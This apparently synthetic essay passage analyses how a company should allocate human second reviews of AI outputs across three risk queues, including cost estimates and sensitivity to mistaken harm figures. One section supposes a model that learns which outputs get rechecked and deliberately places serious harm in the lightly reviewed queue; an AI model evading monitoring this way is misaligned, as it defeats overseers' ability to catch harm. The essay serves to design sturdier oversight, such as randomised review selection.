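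A sample of this size offers little protection against a single disaster. If one of the week's 13,400 outputs is catastrophic, the sample has a 0.4 percent chance of including it.

### If a model learns where the checks are

The allocation assumes that the distribution of harmful outputs stays the same, which could stop being true if the company trains its models on review verdicts. Training would penalise harmful outputs that reviewers catch but might reward those they miss. Over time, this could favour harmful behaviour of the kinds that end up in C, even if the model has no plan to deceive. A model that could work out which outputs get a second review might produce such behaviour deliberately.

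A's 400 reviews would still be worthwhile. Even with every output checked, a harmful output in A causes an average loss of $25,000, far more than one in B or C, so a model trying to do the most damage would still target A. The greater danger is serious harm that looks minor enough for the filter to send it to C.

The company can respond by moving some reviews from B to C. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs in C. With only the random sample, the company has a 31 percent chance of catching at least one. Moving 200 weekly reviews from B to C raises that chance to 75 percent but allows about $690 more harm a week in B. This is a reasonable price if the company has grounds to suspect its model, and probably too much if it doesn't.

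Making the selection unpredictable takes fewer resources. The company can give every output a small chance of a second review and high-scoring outputs a larger one, instead of always checking the 550 highest scores in B. It should also select outputs randomly after the first verdict, so that neither the model's output nor the first reviewer's verdict can depend on which outputs will get a second review.

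First reviewers may also put less effort into a queue that nobody rechecks. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats the quality of human labels as dependent on effort, and therefore on incentives, when people can rely on an AI assistant. It proposes planting tasks on which the assistant deliberately gives a wrong answer. The company could plant such items in C too, but the time for them would have to come from the same budget.

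### If the harm estimates are wrong

The order of the queues stays the same even if the loss estimates are quite far off. A stays ahead of B unless A's true loss per harmful output is below about $3,500, one-fourteenth of the estimate. C overtakes B only if C's true loss per harmful output is above about $7,000, 70 times the estimate.

The number of reviews worth paying for is more sensitive to the estimated loss. With the review and false-block costs used earlier, a second review in B pays only if a missed harm costs more than about $430. If the company has overestimated B's $600 loss by 40 percent or more, the 550 second reviews there cost more than they save. But the mistake would cost little, because each review in B gains only about a dollar after costs even if the estimate is right.

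An average loss estimated from a small sample can also leave out rare disasters. Suppose one in every 1,000 harmful outputs in C causes a loss of $10 million. The average loss then rises from $100 to about $10,100, and a second review in C is worth about $5, more than one in B. With 520 harmful outputs a year in C, this would happen about once every two years. But the random sample contains only about two harmful outputs from C a year, so it would include a disastrous one only about once every 500 years.

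The company therefore has to estimate the worst losses some other way, such as studying incidents at other companies or asking engineers what each kind of output could do if everything went wrong. If a few types of output in C could cause a disaster, the company can move those types to A. That would take far less reviewer time than giving all 10,000 of C's weekly outputs a second review.
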